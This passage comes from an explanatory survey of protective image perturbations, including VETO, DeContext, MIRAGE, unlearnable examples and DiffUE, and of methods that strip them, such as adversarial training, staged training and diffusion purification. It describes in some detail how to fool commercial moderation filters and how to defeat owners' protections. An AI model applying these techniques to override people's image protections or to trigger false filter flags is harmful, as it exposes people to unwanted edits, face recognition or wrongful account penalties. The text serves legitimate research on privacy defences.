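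With the editing technique MasaCtrl, PhotoGuard lowered the match between edit and prompt from 25.0 to 22.9, and DIA lowered it to 18.3. But Hong and colleagues tested nine combinations of backward process and editing technique, and in one of them no protection lowered the match.

### How transformer editors use the source image

Recent editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 use a transformer as their denoiser. The transformer works on tokens, which are lists of numbers, each representing a word or a small patch of an image. At every denoising step, it receives tokens for the instruction, the source photograph and the canvas, which is the picture the editor is generating. The canvas starts as noise and changes at each step, while the source remains available without added noise throughout.

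Information passes between the groups through attention. For each token i, an attention layer computes a weight Aᵢⱼ for every token j. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and token i receives an average of the information in all tokens, weighted by Aᵢⱼ. If most of the weight for an eye's canvas token is on the matching patch of the source photograph, the editor can copy that eye even when the instruction is to create a new scene.

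This makes the older objectives less reliable. *DeContext as Defense* (2025) describes an attempt to protect photographs from FLUX.1 Kontext by raising the training loss, as AdvDM does. The edits had different lighting but still showed the person. The researchers then manually removed the model's attention from canvas tokens to source tokens. After that, the output followed the text and showed no trace of the photograph.

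An owner can't alter the user's copy of the model, so DeContext uses a perturbation to similar effect, reducing the total attention weight that canvas tokens put on the source. Grebe and colleagues argue that this may not be enough, because the little attention that remains can still concentrate on the most informative patches. Their method, VETO, instead spreads the attention out so the canvas receives a blend of the whole photograph.

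VETO measures the spread by entropy:

H(a → b) = −Σ Aᵢⱼ · log Aᵢⱼ, summed over tokens i in group a and tokens j in group b

maximise H(canvas → source) + H(source → canvas) over δ, with the usual budget

The table contrasts this with DeContext's aim, using one canvas token and a source image with only four patches. The weights are invented for illustration, and the rest of the token's attention goes elsewhere.

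| Weights on the four source patches | Total weight | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.097, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.14 |

The first row is a normal edit, where the canvas token draws on the right patch. DeContext pushes the weights towards the second row, where little attention goes to the photograph but almost all of it still falls on that patch. VETO pushes them towards the third row, where 60% of the token's attention still goes to the photograph but is no longer concentrated on any particular part of it.

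The two methods also make different assumptions about the canvas. In a real edit its content depends on the instruction, which the owner doesn't know. DeContext uses pure noise as the canvas, together with a pool of invented instructions, 60 of them in the tests by Grebe and colleagues. VETO leaves the instruction empty and builds a canvas from the protected photograph itself:

canvas at time t = (1 − t) · E(x + δ) + t · η

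where E is the encoder and η is random noise. This resembles the canvas of a half-finished edit. It also gives the gradient a second route back to the pixels, through the canvas as well as through the source tokens.

Grebe and colleagues changed these parts one at a time to see which mattered. On FLUX.2, returning to DeContext's aim of a smaller total weight raised the share of successful edits by 5 percentage points, while sending the gradient through the source tokens instead of the canvas raised it by 19. On FIBO-Edit, a smaller transformer editor, the first change raised the share by 19 points and the second made no difference. Spreading the attention is therefore the main reason for VETO's strength on FIBO-Edit, but the construction of the canvas matters more on FLUX.2.

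### Edits within a scene and in a new scene

To test VETO, Grebe and colleagues built VetoBench, a set of 300 editing tasks. Half of the tasks change something within the existing scene, and the other half place a person or object from the photograph in a new scene. The tasks include defamatory and violent edits, so all the people in the pictures are synthetic.

The researchers used a vision-language model to classify each edit as a success or a failure. An edit failed if the person was no longer recognisable or if flaws made the picture unconvincing. They tried every method at five perturbation budgets and chose the one with the best balance between protection and visible change. The first table covers FLUX.2, which has 32 billion weights. PhotoGuard appears in the version that needs less compute.

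| Protection | Budget | Successful edits, same scene | Successful edits, new scene | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% | 83.3% | – |
| PhotoGuard | 12/255 | 18.0% | 6.0% | 0.22–0.23 |
| EditShield | 8/255 | 6.0% | 5.3% | 0.16–0.18 |
| DeContext | 32/255 | 20.7% | 42.0% | 0.21–0.23 |
| VETO | 4/255 | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.05–0.06 |

Over all 300 tasks, VETO cut the success rate of edits from 81% to 3.33%. EditShield cut it to 5.7%, which means the encoder is still a weak point in this editor. VETO's perturbations were much harder to see than EditShield's. DeContext was least effective on new scenes, where 42% of edits still succeeded.

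FIBO-Edit was harder to disrupt:

| Protection | Budget | Successful edits, same scene | Successful edits, new scene | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.3% | 48.7% | – |
| PhotoGuard | 32/255 | 35.3% | 28.0% | 0.37 |
| EditShield | 32/255 | 10.7% | 24.7% | 0.51–0.55 |
| DeContext | 16/255 | 5.3% | 25.3% | 0.23–0.25 |
| VETO | 12/255 | 5.3% | 14.7% | 0.24–0.27 |

Here VETO and DeContext did equally well within a scene, but VETO did better in new scenes. An owner who tested her protection only on small changes to the existing picture would overestimate it. FIBO-Edit uses a separate model to write a structured description of the source photograph. Grebe and colleagues suggest that this description may help the editor recover details after the perturbation has disrupted attention. Human raters also rated VETO less successful than the automatic judge did, counting 12.7% of its same-scene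 edits on FIBO-Edit and 16.7% of its new-scene edits as successful.

In the comparison, DeContext ran for 100 rounds of optimisation, although its published code uses 800. In a smaller test on 30 pictures, 800 rounds at 32/255 reduced its success rate on FLUX.2 from 40% to 6.7%, the same as VETO at 4/255. But DeContext's perturbations were then very conspicuous, with an LPIPS of 0.51 compared with 0.04, and each picture took more than 22 minutes. VETO with 100 rounds takes about 70 seconds on a data-centre graphics card.

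A determined user will retry a failed edit. When Grebe and colleagues ran each FLUX.2 edit five times with different random seeds, at least one attempt succeeded for 7.3% of tasks with VETO and 51.7% with DeContext.

### Other versions of the editor

VETO needs the editing model's weights, but people often run modified copies of the model. Grebe and colleagues computed perturbations on a compressed version of FLUX.2 and reused them unchanged on four other versions.

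| Version of FLUX.2 | Successful edits, unprotected | Successful edits, VETO |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed, used in the optimisation | 81.0% | 3.3% |
| Full precision | 76.7% | 6.0% |
| Faster version with fewer steps | 76.7% | 4.3% |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA on a painting style | 66.7% | 1.3% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 70.0% | 4.3% |

The result on the smaller model is the most encouraging because that model isn't a modified copy of the larger one, but all five models belong to one family from one developer. To protect against an unrelated editor, the owner can add it as a second surrogate. A single perturbation optimised on both FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit, at a budget of 12/255, reduced the share of successful edits to 1.7% and 7.7% respectively. This covers editors that the owner has thought of and whose weights she can download.

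### Compression and cropping

The 3.33% applies to a user who has the exact file the owner produced. Grebe and colleagues also edited files after a slight crop, after JPEG compression at quality 71, and after compression followed by resizing, which resembles what social networks do to uploads. The table gives the number of successful edits as a percentage of the number for unprotected pictures under the same processing. The last two columns show VETO optimised over random crops, rotations, resizing and compression.

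| Processing | VETO, 4/255 | With random transformations, 8/255 | With random transformations, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Crop | 96% | 30% | 10% |
| JPEG | 99% | 49% | 10% |
| JPEG, then resizing | 102% | 55% | 16% |
| LPIPS of the protected picture | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

The nearly invisible version gives almost no protection after any of these steps, so an owner who posts it on a site that recompresses uploads gains very little, even if nobody tries to remove the perturbation. The version at 16/255 still protects the picture, but it changes it about eight times as much, as measured by LPIPS. Purifying the picture with a diffusion model weakens the two versions optimised over random transformations more than these steps do. Successful edits rise to 94% of the number for unprotected pictures at 8/255 and to 53% at 16/255.

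DCT-Shield addresses the same problem by putting the perturbation in the frequency components that JPEG uses, instead of in the pixels. In the *SPIN* comparison, it made 67% of edits with new instructions fail on Stable Diffusion 3, about the same as PhotoGuard, though that test didn't involve compression.

### MIRAGE: making commercial services refuse

All these methods need an editor whose weights are public. Many people instead use commercial services such as OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, which have secret weights and often give better results. An image's owner could try to find a perturbation by sending a service thousands of trial pictures. Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) estimate in *MIRAGE* that this would cost over 50 dollars per image, and each trial takes 15 to 30 seconds.

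Commercial editing services run each uploaded picture through a moderation filter and refuse to edit it if the filter classes it as prohibited. MIRAGE changes a harmless photograph so that the filter wrongly classes it as prohibited. The service then refuses any editing instruction before it generates anything.

The filters are secret too, so MIRAGE uses eight public models as surrogates. Most are relatives of CLIP, which represents pictures and text as lists of numbers, called embeddings, that lie close together when their meanings are similar. One is an open moderation model. The owner chooses a set of prohibited examples and solves

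maximise the sum over models i of the average over examples y of cos(Fᵢ(x + δ), Fᵢ(y)), with the usual budget

where Fᵢ is the embedding from model i and cos is the cosine similarity. In the main tests, the examples were five sexually explicit images and three text descriptions. These models accept only small images, so MIRAGE scores both a shrunken copy of the whole photograph and random patches at full resolution. Without the patches, Grok's refusal rate at 8/255 fell from 75% to 17%. Protecting one 1,024 × 1,024 picture takes about 15 minutes.

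Nasery and colleagues tested 148 pictures with ordinary editing instructions, such as putting a person in an office, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows refusals for MIRAGE and for Square Attack (last row), which repeatedly queried OpenAI's public moderation filter. The four methods listed after MIRAGE aren't designed to cause refusals, so for these the researchers counted edits that a vision-language model judged to have failed.

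| Protection | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 100% | 88.5% | 94.0% |
| PhotoGuard, costly version | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder version | 12.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| BlurGuard | 9.5% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| TDAE | 14.2% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Square Attack | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

BlurGuard and TDAE are newer methods designed to survive processing or to work on unfamiliar models. Both methods, like PhotoGuard, used a small FLUX.2 model as the surrogate. In the examples Nasery and colleagues show, PhotoGuard and TDAE spoiled that model's edits, but the commercial services produced clean, high-quality pictures from the same files. This test did not include VETO or DeContext, but they also depend on the internals of a known editor.

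MIRAGE probably transfers better because the filters all have to detect much the same prohibited categories, even if the editing models behind them have little in common. Nasery and colleagues add that a company loses less by refusing a harmless edit than by producing an illegal picture, so its filter is likely to err towards refusal.

A perturbation budget of 16/255 leaves visible artefacts. In a smaller test on 48 photographs of people, GPT-Image, Gemini and Grok all refused every picture at that budget. At 8/255, GPT-Image refused about 90% and the other two refused roughly 70% to 77%. At 4/255, the rates were 50% for GPT-Image, 17% for Gemini and 23% for Grok.

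Unlike VETO's faintest perturbations, those from MIRAGE survive ordinary handling. JPEG compression at quality 50, halving the size and a simulated screenshot all left the refusal rate at 100%. A square crop with extra contrast and sharpening, as in a social-media preview, lowered it to between 73% and 77%. A user who knew the method could lower it much further by reversing the optimisation. When Nasery and colleagues did this, using four public embedding models to move the picture away from the prohibited examples, the rate dropped to between 6% and 11%.

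All these rates date from 10 June 2026. Companies can change their filters without announcing it, and Grok's response to the protected pictures varied considerably during that month.

### The drawbacks of a false refusal

MIRAGE blocks wanted edits along with unwanted ones. A relative who wants to brighten a family photograph gets the same refusal as a stranger who wants to undress someone in it. The owner can keep the clean original and send it to people she trusts, but this doesn't help strangers with a legitimate use. The other protections share this drawback, since a perturbation that ruins a malicious edit may also ruin a harmless one. *SPIN* warns that people could use its technique to disrupt legitimate editing, and nothing prevents them from applying MIRAGE to other people's pictures.

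A more serious objection is that MIRAGE makes an innocent photograph resemble pornography to a machine. If a social network or cloud-storage company filters pictures with similar models, it might remove the photograph or suspend the owner's account. Nasery and colleagues tested only editing services, so the size of this risk is unknown. Photographs of children would be the worst case, because a filter that classifies one as sexual material could cause much more trouble than a refused edit.

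An owner could instead use violent images as the prohibited examples, so that the photograph would still be marked as prohibited but not as sexual. This is less reliable than using sexual images. With perturbations limited to 16/255, Grok refused to edit 96% of the photographs protected this way, GPT-Image 73% and Gemini 27%.

Wide use would also give companies a reason to respond, because each protected photograph triggers a false alarm in their filters. They could train the filters to recognise the perturbation, which would remove the protection from every picture already online, and the owners would have no way of knowing. But it may be difficult to train a filter to ignore such perturbations without letting real prohibited images through, which gives MIRAGE some protection against this response.

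Editors that people run on their own computers are unaffected, because they don't have to include a moderation filter. Their edits may be less polished than a commercial service's, but may still be good enough for harassment. Grebe and colleagues designed VETO specifically to counter people who use these local editors, since hosted services can at least moderate requests and add watermarks.

The owner would therefore need both kinds of protection in one perturbation. Nasery and colleagues tried this by adding PhotoGuard's objective for the small FLUX.2 model to their own. In the examples they show, the commercial services refused the pictures and the local editor produced degraded results. They reported no success rates for the combination, which works only if the owner knows which local editor the user will run.

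## Making images useless for training classifiers

A classifier outputs a label, such as a person's name, so the owner of a photograph has no generated picture to spoil. To protect her face, she needs a recognition system to train on her photographs with no sign of trouble, then fail to recognise her in unaltered ones. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) did this by making the training photographs too easy to classify.

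### A shortcut from the perturbation to the label

A classifier's loss is high when it gives the correct label a low probability. Since a photograph with almost no loss barely changes the weights, Huang and colleagues add a pattern that gives away the label, so that the loss falls to nearly zero before the classifier has learned much about the content. The owner finds this error-minimising perturbation by solving

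minimise over θ the average of [the minimum over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ b for every pixel value i

Here f_θ is a surrogate classifier with weights θ, and y is the correct label. Both levels lower the same loss, and the owner alternates between them:

1. Train the surrogate for a few steps on the photographs with their current perturbations.
2. Run projected gradient descent on the perturbations, moving each pixel value in the direction that lowers the loss.
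3. Return to the first step, and stop once the surrogate labels nearly all the training photographs correctly.

The surrogate trains only briefly in each round. With longer training it could reach a low loss from the content alone, which would leave nothing for the perturbation to reduce.

A small case with two classes shows the effect. Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs and reduces each photograph to two numbers. The first, c, is +1 for pointed ears and −1 for floppy ones. Two-thirds of the cats have pointed ears and two-thirds of the dogs have floppy ones. The second, p, is the strength of a faint stripe pattern, and the owner's perturbation gives every cat p = 3 and every dog p = −3. The classifier computes a score

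s = u · c + v · p

and gives "cat" the probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Both weights start at zero, so every probability starts at 0.5. One gradient step of size 1 raises u to 0.17 and v to 1.5, because the stripes are stronger than the ears and always agree with the label.

| Training photograph | Score after one step | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, pointed ears | 0.17 + 4.5 = 4.67 | 0.991 |
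| Cat, floppy ears | −0.17 + 4.5 = 4.33 | 0.987 |
| Dog, floppy ears | −0.17 − 4.5 = −4.67 | 0.991 |
| Dog, pointed ears | 0.17 − 4.5 = −4.33 | 0.987 |

So little error remains that the next step raises u by only 0.002, and the classifier has almost stopped learning about ears. An unprotected photograph contains a little of the stripe pattern by chance. If a photograph of a cat with pointed ears has p = −0.3, its score is 0.17 − 0.45 = −0.28, and the classifier labels it a dog. The stripes are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only in the training set.

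In real photographs, the pattern covers thousands of pixels and is too faint to see. Huang and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and trained ResNet-18, a widely used classifier, on datasets in which every image had its own perturbation. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95% to 20% on CIFAR-10, from 71% to 15% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of tiny photographs, and from 60% to 12% on a hundred classes of larger photographs from ImageNet. Using a single perturbation for each class reduced accuracy further, to 16%, 4% and 3%, but such a perturbation is easier to discover.

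### Raising the loss

The opposite approach still minimises the loss over the weights but maximises it over δ, as Zhao and colleagues did for diffusion models. Huang and colleagues found it weaker for classifiers. Error-maximising perturbations computed separately for each image hardly affected learning. Using one perturbation per class did affect it, but a user who stopped training early could still get about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

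Later versions were much stronger. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images that other researchers had altered so that an existing classifier would mislabel them. The images kept their correct labels, yet the new network's accuracy on unaltered images was 7%, below the 10% expected from guessing. It had probably learned to associate each label with features of another class.

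### When only some images are protected

An owner controls her own photographs but not the rest of the training set. Huang and colleagues protected 80% of CIFAR-10 and left 20% clean. A classifier trained on this mix reached 87% accuracy, compared with 84% when trained on the clean 20% alone. The protected images added very little, but they didn't damage what the classifier learned from the clean ones.

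*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) found more damage, with accuracy falling from 91% when training on only the clean half of the dataset to 70% when protected images were added. Someone training a model who noticed such a drop could discard the protected images, which would suit an owner who only wanted to keep hers out of the model.

To prevent a facial recognition system from learning her face, a person needs to protect every training photograph labelled with her name. Huang and colleagues simulated this by protecting the photographs of 50 people in a training set of more than 10,000 people, using perturbations computed on a separate collection of celebrity photographs. The trained system recognised the 50 people in 16% of their clean photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else.

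But many face-recognition systems compare two photographs and decide whether the faces match, rather than classifying people by name. When Huang and colleagues used the same network in this way, it still worked well on the protected people, because it had learned to describe faces from the thousands of other people in its training data. Such a system doesn't need to train on the owner's photographs, so unlearnable examples can't keep it from matching her face.

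### Why pixel perturbations are fragile

A shortcut works only while it survives in the training images, and users have found several ways to break it. One is adversarial training, in which the user perturbs each image to raise the loss before each weight update. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains that a small change to a protected image can still raise its loss sharply, so the classifier can't depend on the shortcut and has to learn the content. Huang and colleagues had already seen accuracy recover to about 79% with adversarial training. The robust version, REM, adds a third level to the optimisation so that the owner minimises the loss that remains after a simulated adversarial perturbation. This helps until the user trains with larger perturbations than the owner allowed for.

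Methods that need less computation can often remove the protection too. Converting pictures to greyscale removes patterns that depend on colour, and JPEG compression removes fine texture. To resist such methods, Meng, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples*, hid a second picture with recognisable shapes inside each protected one. Classifiers trained on the resulting pictures averaged 33% accuracy on CIFAR-10 across common countermeasures, compared with 39% for the best earlier protection. On an ImageNet subset, the figures were 11% and 23%.

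UEraser, another countermeasure, makes several altered versions of each image and trains the classifier on the one with the highest loss, which is usually the one where the alteration has damaged the shortcut most.

Staged training changes how the network learns from the images instead of altering the images themselves. Dang and colleagues noticed that accuracy on clean test images rises for the first few passes through a protected dataset, then collapses as the network switches to the shortcut. Their program checks for unusually tight clusters in the network's internal representations of each class, which are a sign of the shortcut. When the clusters get too tight, it restores the weights from the previous pass and lowers the learning rate, starting with the earliest layers. The full version also varies the colours of the images and ends with fine-tuning.

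The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images after training on fully protected ones. The one-pixel method changes a single pixel in each image.

| Protection | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | UEraser | Staged training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 20% | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| REM | 22% | 48% | 67% | 79% |
| One pixel | 22% | 21% | 70% | 76% |
| Error-maximising | 7% | 74% | 51% | 85% |

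Staged training recovered at least 75% accuracy every time, though it took about four times as long as ordinary training. Standard remedies for overfitting did far worse, reaching at most 28% in one comparison. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that small changes to a trained network's weights can also recover knowledge that the protection seemed to have kept out.

A user can weaken the protection without knowing how the owner made the perturbation. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, first train a network on protected images until it depends on the shortcut. They then adjust a mixture of 17 standard image operations, such as shearing and blurring, to raise that network's loss while keeping the pictures recognisable. On CIFAR-10 protected with error-minimising noise, a new classifier trained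 on the altered images reached 80% accuracy. Picking the same operations at random gave 77%, so even an unsophisticated user can recover most of the lost accuracy.

### DiffUE: changing the meaning instead of the pixels

Greyscale conversion and compression leave the shape of a face or the direction of the light mostly intact. *DiffUE* (Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) puts the shortcut in features like these. It uses a pre-trained diffusion autoencoder, which splits a picture into two codes. An encoder produces the semantic code, 512 numbers that describe the picture as a whole. Running the denoising steps backwards until the picture resembles noise produces the detail code, which keeps textures and local features. To rebuild the picture, the decoder starts from the detail code and removes noise step by step, guided by the semantic code.

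DiffUE adds its perturbation, z_δ, to the semantic code and leaves the detail code as it is:

minimise over θ the average of [the minimum over z_δ of L(g_θ(D(E(x) + z_δ, x_T)), y)], subject to ‖z_δ‖ ≤ ρ

E is the encoder, D is the decoder, x_T is the detail code and g_θ is the surrogate classifier. This is the two-level minimisation from 2021, except that projected gradient descent changes the 512 numbers instead of the pixels, following the gradient back through the decoder. The method updates the surrogate's weights after every ten of these steps and stops when the surrogate labels more than 99% of the training images correctly. The owner then publishes the decoder's output, which is typically the same picture with slightly different lighting or tone.

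She can also choose what kind of change to make. To steer a portrait towards a smile, she trains a linear classifier to separate the semantic codes of smiling and unsmiling faces. The classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, gives the direction z_M in which codes become more smiling. DiffUE then adds a penalty to the loss:

γ · (1 − cos(z_δ, z_M))

The penalty is zero if the perturbation points exactly towards a smile, γ if it is at right angles to that direction and 2γ if it points the opposite way. Steering is optional and off by default.

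Meerza and colleagues compared DiffUE with three pixel methods: error-minimising perturbations, REM, and SEM, which makes the perturbation resistant to random noise. All three had a budget of 8/255. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered images, with REM and SEM at their strongest settings. Adversarial training used perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Dataset and training | Unprotected | Error-minimising | REM | SEM | DiffUE |
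|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.6% | 12.0% | 31.3% | 25.1% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.9% | 77.0% | 64.6% | 46.9% | 17.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 85.3% | 1.8% | 19.3% | 18.6% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 72.2% | 64.6% | 32.2% | 26.2% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet subset, ordinary | 82.5% | 1.9% | 17.7% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| ImageNet subset, adversarial | 70.2% | 67.9% | 45.5% | 38.6% | 17.2% |

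With ordinary training, DiffUE is no better than the 2021 method. Its advantage appears when the user fights back, and other countermeasures on CIFAR-10 gave a similar result:

| Countermeasure | Unprotected | Error-minimising | REM | SEM | DiffUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 91.3% | 32.7% | 28.5% | 24.2% | 12.4% |
| JPEG | – | 45.2% | 38.1% | 32.9% | 17.2% |
| Greyscale | 91.7% | 83.2% | 63.9% | 34.2% | 14.0% |
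| UEraser | 92.8% | 90.2% | 87.4% | 81.6% | 14.2% |

A countermeasure that itself uses a diffusion model did better, raising accuracy on DiffUE's images to 34%. Meerza and colleagues did not try staged training, which might also recover more accuracy because it doesn't depend on removing anything from the images.

The DiffUE paper describes its changes as at most 4/255, half the size of the other methods', but some must be larger. It reports a PSNR of 32 to 33 dB for the finished images, which corresponds to a typical change of about 6 levels out of 255 per pixel value. The limit ρ was chosen by perturbing only 50 of the 512 numbers and measuring the largest change in the pixels, whereas the method can alter all 512. DiffUE's images are still closer to the originals than those of the pixel methods, but the difference is smaller than a budget half the size would suggest. On CelebA-HQ, a collection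 of celebrity portraits, the PSNR was 32.4 dB for DiffUE and 30.1 dB for error-minimising perturbations.

The portraits are also a weak test of protection, because the classifier only had to tell men from women and guessing gives 50% accuracy. DiffUE reduced accuracy to 50.2%, but the 2021 method had already reduced it to 56.0%. Steering towards curly or black hair gave an accuracy of about 52%.

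### Whether it is still the owner's picture

People prefer the look of DiffUE's pictures to that of pictures protected by pixel methods. Meerza and colleagues recruited 26 photographers, 13 digital artists and 17 social media content creators. Each participant saw 20 sets of portraits and landscapes, and each set contained a clean version and four protected ones. This time the pixel methods had a budget of only 4/255. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated DiffUE's pictures 4.65 for naturalness, compared with 4.90 for the clean originals and 3.76 for error-minimising perturbations, the best of the other methods. They called 98.5% of DiffUE's pictures usable, the same share as for the originals. The highest share for a pixel method was 61.5%.

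None of these questions covers whether the picture is still the one its owner meant to publish. A portrait can look natural and be usable while showing an expression the sitter never had. Three of the 20 sets contained the participant's own portraits, so the researchers could have asked those participants about this.

Pixel noise degrades a photograph without changing what it depicts, and viewers who notice the noise can tell that it was added. They have no such cue when a change looks natural. By default, DiffUE mostly alters light and tone, but its objective places no constraint on facial expressions beyond the overall limit ρ. It could therefore slightly change a face, and the owner might not notice before posting the image.

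How much these edits matter depends on the picture. Someone who already puts filters on her profile photographs may be happy to choose a smile or a warmer tone that also protects them. A press photographer can't add a smile to a mourner, and a person documenting an injury can't let a program alter the skin. A painter may object even to a small shift in colour. For these owners, visible noise may be more honest protection, although it is easier to remove.

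### Classifiers that start from pre-trained weights

In most of these tests, the classifier started with random weights. In practice, developers often take a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet and fine-tune it on their own data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that this defeats much of the protection, even if the developer does nothing to the images.

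The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. TUE is designed to transfer between datasets and training methods, GUE trains a generator to make the perturbations, and BAIT is Li and colleagues' proposed remedy. The last column shows accuracy with both pre-trained weights and JPEG compression at quality 50.

| Protection | Random weights | Pre-trained weights | Pre-trained weights and JPEG |
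|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Error-minimising | 16.4% | 61.8% | 69.9% |
| TUE | 10.7% | 82.7% | 79.7% |
| REM | 15.2% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| GUE | 13.3% | 23.2% | 68.4% |
| BAIT | 10.2% | 14.4% | 17.1% |

On CIFAR-100, error-minimising perturbations gave almost no protection against a pre-trained network, which reached 55.5% accuracy with them and 55.7% without. Such a network already has features that describe the images' content, so it can connect these to the labels as easily as it can learn the shortcut the perturbations provide. When Li and colleagues replaced the pre-trained layers with randomly initialised ones, a few at a time, protection steadily returned.

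BAIT trains its perturbations to outweigh the image's content in the network's classification. It computes one perturbation per class and trains the surrogate on perturbed images with their correct labels. It then adds the perturbation for one class to images of another, such as the cat perturbation to a dog, and adjusts it until the surrogate classifies the image as a cat. BAIT remained effective under JPEG compression until quality 10, where accuracy rose to 68%, but images compressed that heavily look poor.

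Users can also freeze the early layers, so that fine-tuning changes only the later ones. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* that this weakens the protection further. With one older protection, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 14% for a network trained from scratch, 79% with the first two of four blocks frozen, and 12% with the last two frozen instead.

They trace this to the kind of detail each part of the network responds to. The perturbations lie mostly in medium and fine detail, whereas early layers trained on natural photographs respond mainly to broader structure. These frozen layers filter out most of the perturbation before it reaches a layer that is still learning.

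An image owner who knows the exact weights a user will start training from can compute a perturbation that holds the classifier's accuracy to as low as 28%. When training started from other weights, accuracy was at least 45%. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a method that makes a perturbed image's features in the early layers statistically similar to those of a natural photograph. With ImageNet weights and frozen early layers, this method held accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 33%, about three times the accuracy of guessing, compared with 65% for error-minimising perturbations. Accuracy rose to between 45% and 55% when the early layers had been trained specifically to filter out such patterns.

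By this reasoning, DiffUE should work fairly well against pre-trained networks, because early layers let through broad structure, such as its changes in light and tone. Meerza and colleagues report no test of this, so image owners can't yet rely on DiffUE against a developer who starts from pre-trained weights.

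## Testing protections by diffusion purification

Of the countermeasures tried on DiffUE's pictures, one that used a diffusion model recovered the most accuracy. Diffusion models also damaged the perturbations from VETO and from Park and colleagues' protective diffusion model more than compression or resizing did. They work against such different protections because they only need to have learned what ordinary pictures look like, so a user doesn't need to know how the owner made the perturbation.

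### Why noise and denoising remove a perturbation

Purification uses SDEdit's two steps, adding noise and then removing it with a diffusion model. DiffPure, published in 2022, used these steps to defend classifiers against images altered to cause misclassification. Researchers have since applied the same steps to images with protective perturbations.

If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by about 0.06. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is about three times as large. The table shows four neighbouring pixels in a plain blue sky, with noise values invented for illustration.

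| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Protected | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Protected, with noise | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.27 |

The alternating pattern is no longer visible in the last row. The denoiser is trained to minimise squared error, so its best guess is an average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy values, weighted by how likely each one is. Smooth skies are far more common than skies with a faint alternating pattern, so the denoiser treats the perturbation as part of the noise and returns four values near 0.50.

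Adding noise alone isn't enough to remove the perturbation's effect, because a network that has learned the perturbation's pattern can still detect it. Suppose the perturbation shifts each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture up or down by 0.063. A classifier can multiply each value by the sign of its shift and add up the results. The perturbation contributes about 193 to this sum, while the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of only about 11. A classifier trained on the noisy pictures could therefore still learn the shortcut, and the noise would also make the real content harder to learn.

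The user has to add enough noise for purification to remove the perturbation, but too much noise also destroys image detail. The model then has to fill in that detail, which can change a person's face.

### AVATAR and unlearnable examples

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, used purification on pictures that owners had protected against classifiers. Their method, AVATAR, has four steps:

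1. Take a diffusion model that someone has already trained on similar pictures.
2. Run the forward process on each protected picture, stopping while the content is still recognisable.
3. Run the denoising steps from that point back to a finished picture.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on the results, with the original labels.

After purifying a dataset once, the user can train any number of classifiers on it, whereas adversarial training, the strongest earlier countermeasure, has to be repeated for each classifier.

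Dolatabadi and colleagues tested seven protections. Three are familiar from the work on classifiers: error-minimising perturbations, their robust successor REM, and TAP, which raises the loss. DeepConfuse trains a network to produce the perturbations, and NTGA computes them on a surrogate. SHR and AR generate artificial patterns without optimising them on a surrogate. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered pictures.

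| Protection | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, purified | ImageNet subset | ImageNet subset, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 90.2% | 80.1% | – |
| DeepConfuse | 15.8% | 89.4% | – | – |
| NTGA | 11.5% | 88.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| Error-minimising | 24.9% | 91.0% | 1.8% | 72.8% |
| TAP | 7.9% | 90.7% | 9.1% | 76.5% |
| REM | 20.5% | 88.5% | 13.3% | 39.8% |
| SHR | 10.8% | 85.7% | 43.5% | 59.9% |
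| AR | 12.1% | 91.6% | – | – |

Purifying unprotected CIFAR-10 pictures lowers accuracy from 94.5% to 90.2%, so the purifier itself causes about four points of the accuracy loss that remains after protected pictures are purified. Accuracy for error-minimising perturbations, TAP and AR ends up slightly above 90.2%, which means purification removed essentially all of their effect. SHR kept the most effect, with accuracy 4.5 points below that of the purified unprotected pictures.

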